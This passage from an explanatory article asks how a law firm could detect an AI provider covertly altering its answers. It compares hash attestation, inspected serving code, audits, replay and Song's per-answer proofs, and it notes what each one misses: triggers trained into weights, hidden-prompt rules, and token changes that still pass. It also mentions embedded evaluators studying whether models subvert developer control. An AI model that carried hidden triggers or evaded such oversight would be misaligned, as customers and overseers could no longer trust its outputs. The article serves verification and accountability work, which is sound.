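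A provider that gave one customer a different hidden prompt would therefore have to give that customer a different code, and customers could detect this targeted drift by comparing codes. The proof wouldn't help if the shared prompt contained an instruction about merger agreements, because the commitment fixes the prompt without revealing what it says.

At the default settings, a provider could also replace just under half of an answer's tokens and still pass every time. It would need to change far fewer to leave a penalty clause out of a contract review. Song acknowledges that the system isn't meant to catch small changes to the text by a provider that has run the full calculation. A stricter limit of 10 percent would require 2,073 samples per proof instead of 315, or about 6.6 times as much work.

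Song is an independent researcher, and the system is far from production use with the largest models. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics chip, with weaker security settings than the default. The first version also excludes external classifiers, so it wouldn't cover a filter like the one that selected requests in Fable 5.

### Rules that pass a valid proof

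A proof that the same weights handled every request can't reveal a trigger trained into those weights, and neither can a comparison with a local copy. The hash would be the same for everyone, and every proof would pass. But such a trigger can respond only to the model's input, so it can't depend on the firm's account number unless the serving program puts that number, or something that reveals it, into the prompt.

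Even if the provider attests the serving program, the program could contain a line that adds an instruction whenever a request comes from the firm's account. The measurement would be the same every day and for every customer, because every server would run the same program. Somebody has to read the code to find the line. They also have to check what the program loads while it runs, since it might fetch a list of accounts from a database that the measurement doesn't cover.

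| Evidence | What it could establish for the firm | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attested hash of the weights | The same weights answered each request | A trigger trained into the weights |
| Attested program that an expert has inspected | The inspected code handled the request | A rule in settings outside the measurement, or one that the expert overlooked |
| Random audits by an outsider, as proposed by Guo and colleagues | The provider isn't using cheaper models on a large share of the audited traffic | A rare rule, or one tied to the firm's account |
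| Replay with published weights, as proposed by Karvonen and colleagues | The answer is what those weights should produce for this request | A trigger trained into the weights |
| Song's proof for each answer | Most of the calculation and most tokens follow the committed setup | A small change to the text, or a rule inside the hidden prompt |

### Logs, notices and contracts

The provider could also tell the firm what it did. For each request, a useful routing log would record which weights and hidden instructions the provider used, which filters flagged the text, whether anything altered the model's activations, and which rule determined each decision. With such a log, the firm could see within minutes whether merger agreements and leases got the same treatment.

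A log is still only the provider's own claim. Song makes this point about signed receipts, which come from the party the customer wants to check. A signature has some value because it prevents the provider from changing its account later. If an inspector or a court obtained the provider's internal records, a false receipt would be strong evidence against the provider. The firm should therefore ask for the log, or at least a hash of it, with each reply instead of waiting for a dispute.

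The firm could ask for a contract clause requiring the provider to give notice of any change that affects the model's answers. A promise to announce new model versions wouldn't have covered any of the three methods Anthropic listed for Fable 5, since none of them changed the model's label. A better clause would cover added instructions, filters, effort settings, routing and changes to activations, even if they affected only one customer or subject. It would also require the provider to notify the customer directly, not just in a long technical document like Fable 5's system card. The firm would also want the provider to keep the relevant logs and let an independent expert examine them after a complaint.

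A law could impose the same duties on every provider, but it would need equally careful wording. A requirement to report safety incidents or publish a model's test results wouldn't by itself entitle the law firm to be told about a rule for its account. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House at the end of September 2026 wouldn't either. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary. The companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. None of those pledges requires them to tell customers when their answers change.

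### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator with access to the serving system could look for a targeted rule by searching the routing code for conditions that mention accounts or subjects, comparing the settings for a random sample of customers, and rerunning logged requests with the account details removed. NPR quotes researchers who doubt that evaluators can learn much from tests of a model about its behaviour in other settings. That is less of a problem with a routing rule, because an evaluator can read it.

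Inspection and attestation would work well together. A provider might change its code after an evaluator has inspected it. If the evaluator publishes a hash of the inspected code, the firm can use attestation to check that the same code is still handling its requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could examine how it builds and deploys its models. Deployment could include the routing and filters that matter to the law firm. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture. Anthropic is paying for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators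 shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. The assessors can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and monitoring systems, according to the company, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

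However, their assignments are about other risks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) outlines a plan for six of the group's staff to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. An evaluator might find a customer-specific rule by accident, but none of the four is assigned to check whether customers get equal service.

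Critics also doubt that the terms meet Altman's pledge. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve research team members and choose which of its employees they speak to. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but says their access is "nothing like employee level"; for example, they can't read the company's Slack messages.

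### What providers want to keep secret

The companies have real reasons to be cautious about disclosure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that they fear evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. They have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Disclosing routing logs could also expose other customers' business, and publicly describing every filter would help people evade them. Anthropic made the latter argument as part of its case for its invisible safeguard.

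It is harder to settle who decides what counts as a secret. According to Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over publication in early October, weeks after promising evaluators independence. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions. Apollo's terms, quoted by thezvi, also bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

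The law firm needs to know whether its merger reviews got different treatment. It has no use for most of what providers want to protect, such as the weights, the wording of a filter or another customer's logs. A provider that worries about people probing its filters could send each customer a monthly count, such as "40 of your 5,000 requests received a modified answer", without identifying the requests. Someone trying to evade a filter would have to wait weeks for a single total, but the firm would know to start checking its merger reviews by hand.
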